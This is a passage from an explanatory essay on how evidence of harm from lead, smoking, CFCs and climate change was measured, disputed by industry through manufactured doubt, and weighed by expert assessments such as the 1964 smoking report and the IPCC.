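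CDC later reported that the American average had fallen to 2.8 micrograms by 1991. On the curve that Lanphear and colleagues fitted, a fall from 15.8 to 2.8 corresponds to a gain of nearly five IQ points for a child. American children may therefore have gained about as much as the shift in the worked example, although the national averages include adults.

### Smoking: a habit too common to stand out

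In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought X-rays were simply revealing cases that earlier doctors had missed. Others suspected car exhaust or the tar on new roads. Cigarettes were another candidate, but about four in five British men used tobacco, and most of them never developed lung cancer.

One way to test the idea would have been to follow a group of healthy people until some fell ill. Lung cancer was rare enough that this would have required many thousands of people and several years. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill used a faster design, the case-control study, which starts with people who are already ill. Interviewers asked lung cancer patients in London hospitals about their past smoking. For each one, they put the same questions to a patient of the same sex and similar age who had a different disease.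 Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, gave these figures for men:

| | Lung cancer patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 647 | 622 |
| Non-smokers | 2 | 27 |

At first sight the groups look alike, since 99.7% of the cancer patients smoked and so did 95.8% of the others. The difference is in the non-smokers. Among the cancer patients, the odds of being a smoker were 647 to 2, or about 324. Among the other patients they were 622 to 27, or about 23. The odds ratio is one divided by the other:

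(647 / 2) / (622 / 27) = (647 × 27) / (2 × 622) ≈ 14.

These figures cannot show directly what share of smokers get lung cancer, because the researchers chose how many healthy and sick people to include. The odds ratio avoids this problem. Suppose a population has S smokers, each with a risk p of the disease, and N non-smokers, each with a risk q. The cases are Sp smokers and Nq non-smokers. If the researchers take a fraction f of everyone without the disease as controls, these are fS(1 − p) smokers and fN(1 − q) non-smokers. In the odds ratio S, N and f all cancel, which leaves

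[p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)].

When the disease is rare, 1 − p and 1 − q are both close to 1, so the result is close to p / q. Smokers in the study therefore had roughly fourteen times the risk of non-smokers.

That estimate depends heavily on there being only two non-smokers among the men with lung cancer. With one more, the odds ratio would have been about 9. A standard calculation gives the original estimate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 59, and even the bottom of that range is a large effect. The link also appears in how much the men smoked. Among those with lung cancer, 168 smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 84 of the other patients.

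Patients might also have exaggerated their smoking because they believed it had made them ill, or interviewers might have pressed them harder. Doll and Hill checked for this by looking at patients who had been diagnosed with lung cancer when they were interviewed but turned out not to have it. The smoking these patients reported resembled that of the other patients without lung cancer, not that of the patients who had it.

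In 1951 Doll and Hill began a cohort study, in which researchers record people's exposure first and then wait to see who falls ill. They wrote to every doctor in Britain, and about 40,000 sent back usable answers about their smoking. Because the doctors answered before they became ill, a later diagnosis could not bias their answers. The study also measured death rates directly, which a case-control study cannot do. By 1956, lung cancer was killing 0.07 per 1,000 non-smoking men each year and 1.66 per 1,000 of the heaviest smokers. The researchers also counted deaths from every other cause, and found that smoking killed people through heart disease and bronchitis too. After fifty years, Doll and colleagues found that lifelong smokers had died about ten years earlier than non-smokers, and that those who stopped at 30 had avoided nearly all of that loss.

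The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smokers might get more lung cancer because the same genes made people both want to smoke and prone to the disease. *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Cornfield et al., 1959) showed that if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers and a hidden trait explains all of it, the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers. A trait present in 20% of non-smokers, for example, would have to be present in 180% of smokers, which is impossible. A rarer trait could in theory fit, but nobody had found one, and it would also have had to explain why the risk fell when people quit smoking.

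### CFCs: inert and far away

Manufacturers valued CFCs because they do not burn, poison people or react with other materials. For the same reason, nobody had much cause to look for them in the air. The British scientist James Lovelock could measure them with the electron capture detector, which he had invented in 1957. A weak radioactive source inside the detector produces a steady current of electrons. Molecules that contain chlorine capture some of the electrons, and the drop in the current shows how much of the substance is present. The detector could find CFCs at a few parts per trillion.

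On a voyage from Britain to Antarctica in 1971–72, Lovelock found the compound CFC-11 in the air all the way south. Compared with the industry's production figures, his measurements suggested that most of the CFC-11 ever made was still in the atmosphere. Lovelock had measured the exposure accurately but misjudged its effect, writing in 1973 that the compound's presence posed "no conceivable hazard".

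Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what would eventually happen to the gas. Rain does not wash it out, and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks it down. In *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), they reasoned that it must drift up into the stratosphere, above most of the ozone, where strong ultraviolet light would split it and release a chlorine atom:

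CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

The chlorine atom then takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine again:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together the last two reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen, leaving the chlorine able to react again. A single chlorine atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction stops it. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would last between 40 and 150 years in the atmosphere, so most of the harm from the gas already released was still to come.

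The argument that ozone would decline rested on laboratory chemistry. Scientists expected a loss of several per cent over many decades. Ozone varies by more than that from one season to the next, so the decline would have been hard to see.

The first clear evidence of ozone loss came from Antarctica, where few people had expected it. The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley Bay station since 1957, using an instrument that compared two wavelengths of sunlight, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, reported that the October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200. (At 300 units, the ozone overhead would form a layer 3 millimetres thick if brought down to the ground.) The team had delayed publishing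 until a second instrument confirmed the loss.

A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. Its software kept the low readings but marked anything below 180 units as a possible error, according to Friedrich Pukelsheim's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), which contradicts a popular story that the software threw them away. NASA scientists noticed a cluster of these marks in 1984 and compared them with readings from a ground station at the South Pole, which was reporting normal ozone because its staff were using the instrument incorrectly. The scientists were still investigating when the British paper appeared. The satellite data then showed that the hole covered most of Antarctica.

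The discovery had rapid political effects, but it did not show what had caused the hole. The 1974 reactions could not explain it, because they need free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at the height where the ozone was disappearing. In 1986, Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that reactions on icy clouds in the polar winter turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can split in spring. Other scientists blamed the Sun, which can produce nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone, or winds that carried ozone-poor air up from below.

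In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew from southern Chile into the ozone hole to decide between these explanations. The Sun would have produced extra nitrogen oxides, but the instruments found unusually little. Rising air would have brought up more of the gases that are common lower down, but there was less of these too. *Ozone Destruction by Chlorine Radicals Within the Antarctic Vortex* (Anderson, Brune and Proffitt, 1989) describes what one plane recorded as it crossed the edge of the cold, rotating air mass over Antarctica. In late August, chlorine monoxide was already far higher inside the edge, while most of the ozone was still there. By mid-September, ozone dropped sharply at the same places where chlorine monoxide rose. There was enough chlorine to account for most of the loss.

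### What the measurements had in common

The researchers who succeeded had a baseline, a measure of exposure, a comparison, and data that the producers did not control. When one of these was missing, careful work could still mislead. Kehoe measured lead for decades without an unexposed comparison group. NASA's satellite covered all of Antarctica, but its record was too short to show what ozone levels had been before the damage began. The comparison could be between places instead of groups of people, as when the 1987 flights compared the air on either side of the edge of the Antarctic air mass.

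Data collected independently of the producer mattered because other scientists could check a result without the producer's permission. Independent work could still contain errors, as Needleman's graphs did, and some industry figures were useful, such as the records of CFC production.

Much of the crucial evidence also came from work done for other reasons. Patterson was dating rocks, the blood survey was part of a general study of the nation's health, and the scientists at Halley Bay began measuring ozone seventeen years before anyone suspected that CFCs could destroy it. Ice and teeth preserved a record of lead that researchers could measure decades later. Ozone leaves no comparable record, so if the British Antarctic Survey had stopped its measurements to save money, nobody could have recovered the missing data.

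## How producers kept the evidence in dispute

The arguments continued even after good measurements were available, partly because the firms that sold the products prolonged the dispute. Scientists routinely dispute new findings, and mostly do so honestly. Manufactured doubt, by contrast, is a deliberate effort by interested parties to make evidence of harm look less settled than it is. To show that a company did this, historians compare its public statements with what its staff wrote in private, usually in files that lawsuits forced the company to hand over.

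The producers of lead, asbestos, cigarettes and oil used four main methods to keep the evidence in dispute. They demanded proof of harm before they would change anything, paid for research and controlled the results, promoted other explanations for the injuries, and attacked individual researchers.

### Demanding proof: Kehoe's rule

In October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded gasoline, began to hallucinate, and several died. The following May, the US Surgeon General held a conference on whether the fuel also endangered the public. Robert Kehoe, then a young doctor whom General Motors had hired to investigate the illnesses, promised on the industry's behalf that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, sales would be "discontinued from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a valuable material "on the basis of opinions".

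Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains why this suited the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. If the fuel was harmless, the company had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, proof would take many years while the public bore the risk. No law bound the company to its promise, and Kehoe did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

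A physician named Touart, who had treated some of the workers, wanted the opposite rule, under which the fuel would stay off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. That is just as hard to satisfy, because no study can prove that a substance never injures anyone. A rule between the two would weigh the stakes. Let p be the chance that a product does serious harm, H the size of that harm and B the benefit of keeping it on sale. Stopping sales is the better choice on average when

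pH > B, or p > B / H.

If the harm from a product would be ten times its benefit, a 10% chance of that harm is enough to justify stopping sales. Kehoe's rule required the chance to be close to 100% before sales were stopped, however large the harm would be. Touart's rule allowed sales only if the chance of harm was close to zero, even when the benefit was large.

B is only the product's advantage over the next best option, so a company can also win the argument by denying that other options exist. In April 1925 Thomas Midgley, who ran the General Motors laboratory that developed tetraethyl lead, told the American Chemical Society that it was the only known material that would reduce engine knock. Kovarik (2005) found in *ETHYL* that Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene also reduced knock. In internal memos he had called alcohol "the fuel of the future".

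### Owning the research on lead

After the conference, a government committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline, but warned that wider and longer use might prove more dangerous and urged the Public Health Service to ask Congress for money for long-term studies. The service instead took the advice of Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, and left further research to the industry. The lead industry built and equipped a laboratory for him in Cincinnati and paid his salary, except for one dollar a year from his university.

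The companies had already gained a say in how research they paid for was reported. When General Motors commissioned the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals, the Bureau agreed to submit drafts to Ethyl for "comments, criticism and approval", according to Needleman and Gee. Bureau staff also had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in internal letters.

Kehoe held that people naturally absorb lead, that the body can get rid of it, that it does no harm below a threshold, and that the public's exposure was far below that threshold. He put the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. Lanphear's team later found that a child has already lost about four IQ points by the time the level reaches 10 micrograms per decilitre, a sixth of Kehoe's threshold for children.

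Kehoe compared people who worked with the gasoline additive to people who did not. Workers at the Dayton plant who never handled it had lead in their bodies. So did ten men from an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, which Kehoe had chosen because nobody had sold leaded gasoline in the city. Two Harvard doctors, Joseph Aub and David Edsall, replied that healthy people rarely carry lead, and Edsall concluded that Kehoe's team must have made a mistake. Kehoe was closer to the truth on this point, since ordinary Americans were already swallowing lead in their food. But he also inferred that a common level must be natural and harmless, and Clair Patterson's measurements later refuted that inference.

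Suppose everyone in a town carries 20 units of lead and workers at a plant carry 25. Comparing the two groups measures only the effect of the extra 5 units. If the 20 units they share had already lowered everyone's intelligence, the two groups would still look much alike.

Kehoe knew that a control group could be contaminated with lead, because it had happened to his guinea pigs. He told the conference that he had put leaded gasoline on the skin of some animals and left others untreated, and that the untreated ones contained almost as much lead. He traced the contamination to dust from old additive cans in the same room, and admitted that it was enough to "completely spoil the experiment". He eventually accepted a similar criticism of the Dayton comparison, which is why he went to the Mexican village with the lead-glazed dishes.

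In 1966 Kehoe told a US Senate committee that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive", as Needleman recounts. This was probably true, since his laboratory had done nearly all the research in the field for forty years. None of this proves that Kehoe doubted his own conclusions. There is stronger evidence that Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, had private doubts. Hayhurst declared leaded gasoline safe at the 1925 conference. A week earlier, he had written privately that he could "quite agree" with a government scientist who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but feared that such restrictions would hold back progress.

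### Asbestos results that stayed in the files

In 1936 Johns-Manville and other asbestos companies agreed to pay the Saranac Laboratory, in New York State, to expose animals to asbestos dust. Johns-Manville's lawyer, Vandiver Brown, specified in a letter that the results would belong to the companies, which would decide whether and how to publish them. In 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, reported that nine of eleven mice in one experiment had developed lung tumours.

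Gardner did not think this settled the matter, because he had no proper comparison group and that strain of mice may have been prone to tumours. He looked for money to repeat the work properly, failed to get it, and died in 1946. The companies then agreed to leave any reference to cancer or tumours out of the published version, which appeared in 1951. Results from eleven mice would not have justified a ban, but other laboratories could have repeated the experiment, if they had known about it, a decade before Richard Doll found the cancers in factory workers.

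The companies also influenced studies of their workers. Anthony Lanza, a doctor at the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company, examined asbestos workers around 1930. Before he published in 1935, Johns-Manville's lawyers read his draft and asked him to give full weight to whatever was favourable. Needleman and Gee report that in other early studies, manufacturers had the word "cancer" replaced with "tumour" or "malignancy", which fewer readers would have understood.

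### The Frank Statement and other explanations for cancer

Cigarette companies could not suppress the early evidence, because independent researchers had already published it. On 14 December 1953 the heads of most of the large American companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response, according to *Conspiring to Fight Science*. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* says that John Hill, who ran a public relations firm, persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it.

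Three weeks later, 448 newspapers carried a full-page advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". Frontline's *A Frank Statement* reproduces the text. The companies called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and said they believed their products were not injurious. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and that the statistics could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life. They also promised to fund research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by a respected scientist and advised by a board with no stake in the industry.

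Some of the tobacco companies' own scientists already disagreed with the companies' public position on smoking and cancer. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist visited laboratories inside and outside the industry in the United States and Canada, and reported that all but one of the people he met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, wrote in 1962 that much of his department's data was unpublished because it dealt with cancer-causing compounds or material the company might patent. In 1998 the chairman of Philip Morris still said he did not know whether anyone had died from smoking.

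The committee gave money to real scientists, but mostly for work that didn't examine whether smoking harmed health. Its scientific head, Clarence Cook Little, testified in 1960 that it had done no studies of tobacco smoke, and it sponsored no surveys of smokers' health. When researchers surveyed its grant holders in 1989, only one in six said their project had anything to do with smoking and health, although most respondents believed that smoking caused serious disease. The companies could therefore advertise their support for research without much risk that it would produce evidence against smoking.

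A 1969 internal document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson contains the line "Doubt is our product". In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, described nearly twenty years of strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He worried that this was no longer enough, because the public needed other explanations to believe in. The two he proposed were that smokers are a different kind of person from non-smokers and would fall ill anyway, and that the diseases have many causes. The second is true but is no defence, since smoking can still be responsible for most cases of a disease with many causes.

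### Exxon's own projections

To test what ExxonMobil had known, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every global warming projection they could find that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003. Their 2023 paper, *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compares each projection with the temperatures that followed. The projections came from 12 of more than 100 documents, according to CNN's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*.

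Between 63% and 83% of the company's projections were accurate. On average, they implied warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched projections by governments and universities within the margin of error. In a conference abstract, Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) add that the company's scientists correctly rejected a coming ice age and predicted when the human influence on temperature would first become detectable.

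In public, ExxonMobil emphasized scientific uncertainty. In 2000 it ran a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science". The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) quotes Supran's charge that the company exaggerated uncertainties, criticized climate models and feigned ignorance about when warming would be measurable. ExxonMobil rejects these conclusions.

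Unlike in the Saranac case, Exxon's scientists published some of their work. An accurate projection also doesn't prove that the scientists were sure of it at the time. The charge against Exxon is that it told the public the science was much less certain than its own scientists had found. The projections support this charge well because they include the scientists' estimates of their own uncertainty.

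### Attacks on researchers

Yandell Henderson, who gave the 1925 warning about leaded gasoline, had earlier refused to join the Bureau of Mines study because General Motors was paying for it. Soon afterwards he lost long-standing contracts with both the Bureau and Standard Oil, one of Ethyl's owners. Forty years later, Ethyl staff visited Patterson and, he said, tried to "buy me out" with research money. He then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and some of Caltech's trustees tried to have him dismissed.

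Patterson gave this account in a letter to Needleman in 1992, and contracts can end for ordinary reasons. Two similar cases are harder to explain as chance, but neither proves who gave the order. Kehoe attacked Patterson openly. Reviewing Patterson's 1965 paper, he called its author "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that other scientists could see the argument and demolish it.

Accusations can also be partly right. The misconduct complaint against Needleman failed, but it did bring the errors in his graphs to light.

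### Honest doubt

Ronald Fisher took consulting fees from British tobacco manufacturers, but his objection to the smoking studies followed from views he had held for decades. He had pioneered the randomized experiment, in which chance decides who receives a treatment, so that hidden differences between the groups tend to cancel out. Nobody had assigned people to smoke at random, so the same genes might, as he suggested, have led people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer.

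In 1958 he reported that smoking habits differed distinctly in 24% of identical twin pairs (51 pairs studied) and 51% of fraternal pairs (31 studied), which suggested that genes affect smoking. He also noticed that lung cancer patients in Doll and Hill's first study were slightly less likely than other patients to say they inhaled, the opposite of what one would expect if smoke caused the disease.

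The twin data showed at most that genes influence smoking. Fisher had no evidence that the same genes cause cancer, and Cornfield's 1959 calculation made such a hidden trait implausible. Larger studies later found that people who inhaled deeply did have a higher risk. Because identical twins share their genes, comparing a twin who smoked with one who never did tests Fisher's idea directly. Hjelmborg and colleagues (2017) made this comparison using Nordic records and found that the smoker had about five times the other twin's risk of lung cancer. In 1972, ten years after Fisher died, Panzer was recommending a version of Fisher's idea, even though the case against it was already strong.

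Some alarms were also mistaken. Kehoe told the 1925 conference about a filling station worker whose dentist blamed leaded gasoline for his bad gums. The man had trench mouth, a common infection, and recovered within days of proper treatment. Campaigners can overstate a risk, and a company that asks for better evidence is not necessarily acting in bad faith. But the European Environment Agency points out that sponsoring, publishing and criticizing research is expensive, so companies can usually do much more of it than public health groups can.

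### How much delay did doubt cause?

In the early 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency was preparing a risk assessment of second-hand smoke. Philip Morris, with help from Congressman Thomas Bliley, followed what it called a "sand in the gears" strategy. Landman and Glantz (2009) estimate that this delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. The delay may not have prolonged people's exposure to smoke by the same amount.

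Estimating how long a campaign delayed action in a whole case would require knowing what governments and consumers would have done without it. In January 1954, when the tobacco industry's Frank Statement appeared, 41% of Americans told the polling firm Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. By 1999 the share was 92%. That belief would have taken some of those 45 years to spread even without the campaign, because smokers were addicted and had their own reasons to disbelieve bad news.

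Industry funded research on leaded gasoline for forty years, so that research delayed action by roughly forty years at most. The actual delay it caused was probably shorter, since Patterson's clean methods for measuring lead did not exist until the 1950s. Entrenchment can also delay action when no private company is defending the product. The Soviet state owned its asbestos mines, and Russia still mines asbestos today.

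## What scientific assessments contributed

Every study of a harmful product has some weakness, so a company can keep a dispute going for years by attacking studies one at a time. A scientific assessment makes this harder because an appointed group of experts formally reviews the evidence as a whole. The experts usually read published work rather than do new research. They judge how reliable it is and give officials one answer in place of thousands of papers. Opponents can still reject the answer, but they look less convincing if they helped choose the experts.

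### The US committee on smoking

By 1957 the US Public Health Service held that heavy smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. Its head, Surgeon General Leroy Burney, said so that July and again in a medical journal in 1959, but cigarette consumption kept rising. In 1961 the American Cancer Society and three other health organizations asked President Kennedy for a national commission. They wanted a solution that would "interfere least with the freedom of industry", according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. The next year Burney's successor, Luther Terry, announced an expert committee.

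Terry asked health organizations, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute to help choose the members. They compiled a list of more than 150 scientists and doctors, and any organization could strike any name without giving a reason. The group also removed people who had taken a public position on smoking. Terry picked ten of the rest, including a surgeon, a chemist and a statistician. None of them specialized in smoking and health, so they had a lot to learn, but it was hard for the industry to call them biased because it could have vetoed any of them. Staff had to be neutral too. According to the online encyclopedia article *Smoking and Health*, tobacco lawyers forced the committee's first executive director to resign after he told a journalist that the evidence "definitely suggests" a danger.

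The committee's only task was to judge the hazard. Terry left proposals for action to a later phase, so the members did not have to agree about taxes or tobacco farming. Between November 1962 and January 1964 they reviewed about 7,000 papers with the help of more than 150 consultants, and invited the cigarette companies to send evidence. *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024), an account by former members and staff, describes a crisis in May 1963, when officials abruptly shortened the timetable. The members threatened to resign together at a press conference and kept control of the work.

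### Criteria for inferring cause

Nobody could ethically make people smoke for thirty years to see what happened, so the committee had to infer cause from associations. Its report states that statistics alone cannot prove a causal link and that the decision is a matter of judgment. The members based theirs on five criteria:

- **Consistency.** Different researchers should find the same association by different methods. The committee had 29 case-control studies of lung cancer and seven large cohort studies.
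- **Strength.** A large difference in risk is harder to blame on a flaw in the study. Average smokers had nine to ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at least twenty times.
- **Specificity.** The exposure should go with a particular disease.
- **Timing.** The exposure should come first, as it did in the cohort studies.
- **Coherence.** A causal link should fit what else is known. Lung cancer rose some decades after cigarette smoking did, for example, and people who quit had a lower risk than those who carried on.

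Strength also helps to answer the objection that lung cancer has many causes. If smoking multiplies the risk by R, the share of smokers' cases that would not have occurred without it is

(R − 1) / R.

When R is 10, the share is 90%.

Specificity was the weakest of the five criteria, because smokers also had higher rates of several other diseases. The committee treated none of the criteria as sufficient on its own. In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, who had worked with Richard Doll on the British smoking studies, published a longer list of nine considerations, which epidemiologists still teach. Neither list includes a rule for weighting the items, so two careful committees could reach different conclusions from the same studies.

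The members argued over the word "cause" at several meetings before deciding to use it. They concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men and are the most important cause of chronic bronchitis. For emphysema and heart disease they reported only an association. They also called smoking a "habituation" instead of an addiction, a judgment a later Surgeon General reversed in 1988.

### Sales, labels and the British report

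Terry released the report on Saturday 11 January 1964, when the stock market was closed. LeMaistre and colleagues write that cigarette consumption fell by 15% over the next three months, but by only 5% over the whole year. Consumption per adult never returned to its 1963 peak of 4,345 cigarettes a year, and by 2022 it had fallen to 759. Later taxes, smoking bans and help with quitting contributed to that long decline, so the report can account for only part of it.

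In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, issued a rule requiring a strong health warning on cigarette packets and in advertisements. Congress was slower and more cautious. The next year it replaced the rule with a law requiring a milder warning, on packets only, and cigarette advertisements stayed on American television and radio until January 1971.

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body in London, had reached similar conclusions in 1962, after three years' work. Its committee named cigarettes as a cause of lung cancer and bronchitis and a probable contributor to heart disease. Unlike the American committee, it also recommended measures, including higher taxes and limits on advertising. Britain banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965, more than five years before the United States, but British packets carried no warning until 1971, about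 five years after American ones. With only two countries to compare, it is hard to say whether including recommendations made a difference.

### The ozone assessments

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, several governments and agencies reviewed the evidence on CFCs separately and reached different conclusions. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, 16% in 1979 and between 5% and 9% in 1982. British government reviews expressed more doubt that the threat was serious. Negotiators could cite whichever review suited their country.

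Robert Watson, a NASA scientist, helped persuade the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and other agencies to sponsor a joint assessment. About 150 scientists from eleven countries worked on the assessment, which was dated 1985. Governments that disagreed about limits on CFCs now had the same description of the chemistry and the same estimates.

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, governments must reconsider the limits at least every four years on the basis of new assessments. WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* explains that the leaders of the scientific panel also bring new problems directly to the treaty's meetings. For the latest assessment, authors had to finish a second draft by the end of January 2026, and outside scientists reviewed it in the spring. Authors could cite only papers accepted for publication by 1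 June. Scientists then met in Geneva in July to settle the executive summary, which governments do not edit line by line.

*Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), includes the finished executive summary, and the full report is due at the end of the year. The previous assessment, from 2022, forecast that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). Such forecasts help officials interpret a bad year. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records, but NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

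Repeating the review also exposes mistakes in the treaty. Governments had exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks (raw materials). They assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline, as Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain. The 2022 assessment found that factories were emitting more of these chemicals than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

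Governments do not always fix the problems that scientists find. In November 2026 the treaty's experts told governments that the air contained more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions could explain. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the governments encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked for more analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

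### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which WMO and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988, gives governments a much larger role. Governments first agree on the outline of a report, and then they and observer organizations nominate authors. Hicks and Ward explain that a small group of officers called the bureau selects the authors from these nominees and from other experts known for their work. The authors are unpaid.

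Under the IPCC's (2018) procedures, authors write a first draft for experts to review and a second for both experts and governments. Government delegates then meet the authors for about a week to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, and everyone must agree. The authors can refuse any wording that contradicts the underlying report. Governments "accept" the much longer full report without debating each line. IPCC (2024) defines acceptance as agreement that the report is comprehensive, objective and balanced.

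*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) argues that this process gives scientists and governments joint ownership of the findings. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in treaty negotiations. Delegates can also soften the text. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*, which draws on an account by the only outlet allowed to watch the session, describes how the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the summary published in March 2023.

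In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. In 2001 the panel judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2007 it judged this very likely, and in 2013 it called human influence as a whole extremely likely to be the dominant cause. By 2021 it described human influence on warming as unequivocal. The probability definitions let readers follow how the judgment changed, but only if they know them. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people who read "very likely" in IPCC sentences typically took it to mean well below 90%.

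Consensus among so many governments is slow. Suppose that each of 195 governments has a 99% chance of accepting a sentence and decides independently. The chance that all of them accept it is

0.99¹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.14.

Real governments bargain and follow their allies, so the odds are better than this, but the authors often have to either weaken a sentence or extend the meeting.

The same rule applies to the schedule. In October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time to agree when to publish the next three reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many want all three in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come later. Supporters of a slower schedule have argued that developing countries need more time to review drafts and contribute research. Their concern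 is reasonable, since authors from rich countries have long dominated the panel, but the delay could leave governments relying on evidence from the previous set of reports in the 2028 review.

### Do assessments cause action?

Burney's statements and the 1964 report came to similar conclusions about smoking, so American opinion can help to compare their effects. In 1958, a year after Burney's first statement, 44% of Americans said smoking caused cancer, little more than the 41% who had blamed it for lung cancer in 1954. By 1968 the figure was 78%. The questions differed slightly and the evidence had grown, but the sudden drop in cigarette consumption in early 1964 is hard to explain without the report.

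On 4 March 1988 the chairman of DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in emissions. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists organized by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company was already developing substitutes, so the panel may have affected the timing more than the eventual decision.

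These are favourable examples. The IPCC has published six full assessments since 1990, with growing certainty that humans are warming the climate, but fossil-fuel emissions remain near their record high. An assessment can also help prolong a harm, as when a US committee concluded in 1926 that there were no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline.

Counting how often action follows an assessment is also misleading, because governments tend to commission one when they are already inclined to act. Suppose 50 governments are inclined to regulate a product and 50 are reluctant, and that 60% of the inclined governments and 10% of the reluctant ones will act regardless of any report. If 40 of the inclined governments and 10 of the reluctant ones commission an assessment, 25 of the 50 governments with an assessment will act, compared with 10 of the 50 without one, even though the assessments had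 no effect.

| | Inclined | Reluctant | Governments that act |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an assessment | 40 | 10 | 24 + 1 = 25 of 50 |
| Without one | 10 | 40 | 6 + 4 = 10 of 50 |

Governments with an assessment are two and a half times as likely to act as those without one, even though the assessments had no effect. Something like this probably happened with smoking. When Terry proposed the committee in 1962, he noted that medical opinion had already shifted and that Italy had moved to forbid tobacco advertising.

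### Why some have more influence

*Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), a collection of case studies edited by Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues, traces the influence of assessments to three qualities. An assessment has salience if it answers a question its users face at the time, credibility if they trust the science, and legitimacy if they think the process treated their views and interests fairly. Different users can judge the same report differently, and improving one quality can damage another. For example, letting the tobacco industry veto members of the 1964 committee made the committee more legitimate but excluded the people who knew the subject best.

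A US programme on acid rain ran for ten years from 1980, cost more than $500 million and produced respected science. It lacked salience because its final report arrived after Congress had largely settled the 1990 law on the subject. The early IPCC had trouble with legitimacy because few of its authors came from developing countries. *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, a book chapter on the panel's authors, links such imbalances to wider patterns of economic and cultural dominance.

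The three qualities are easier to recognize afterwards than to predict. A government may call the process unfair because it dislikes the conclusion. Its complaint about legitimacy is then a result of the report's failure to persuade rather than a cause of it.

### When experts understate a risk

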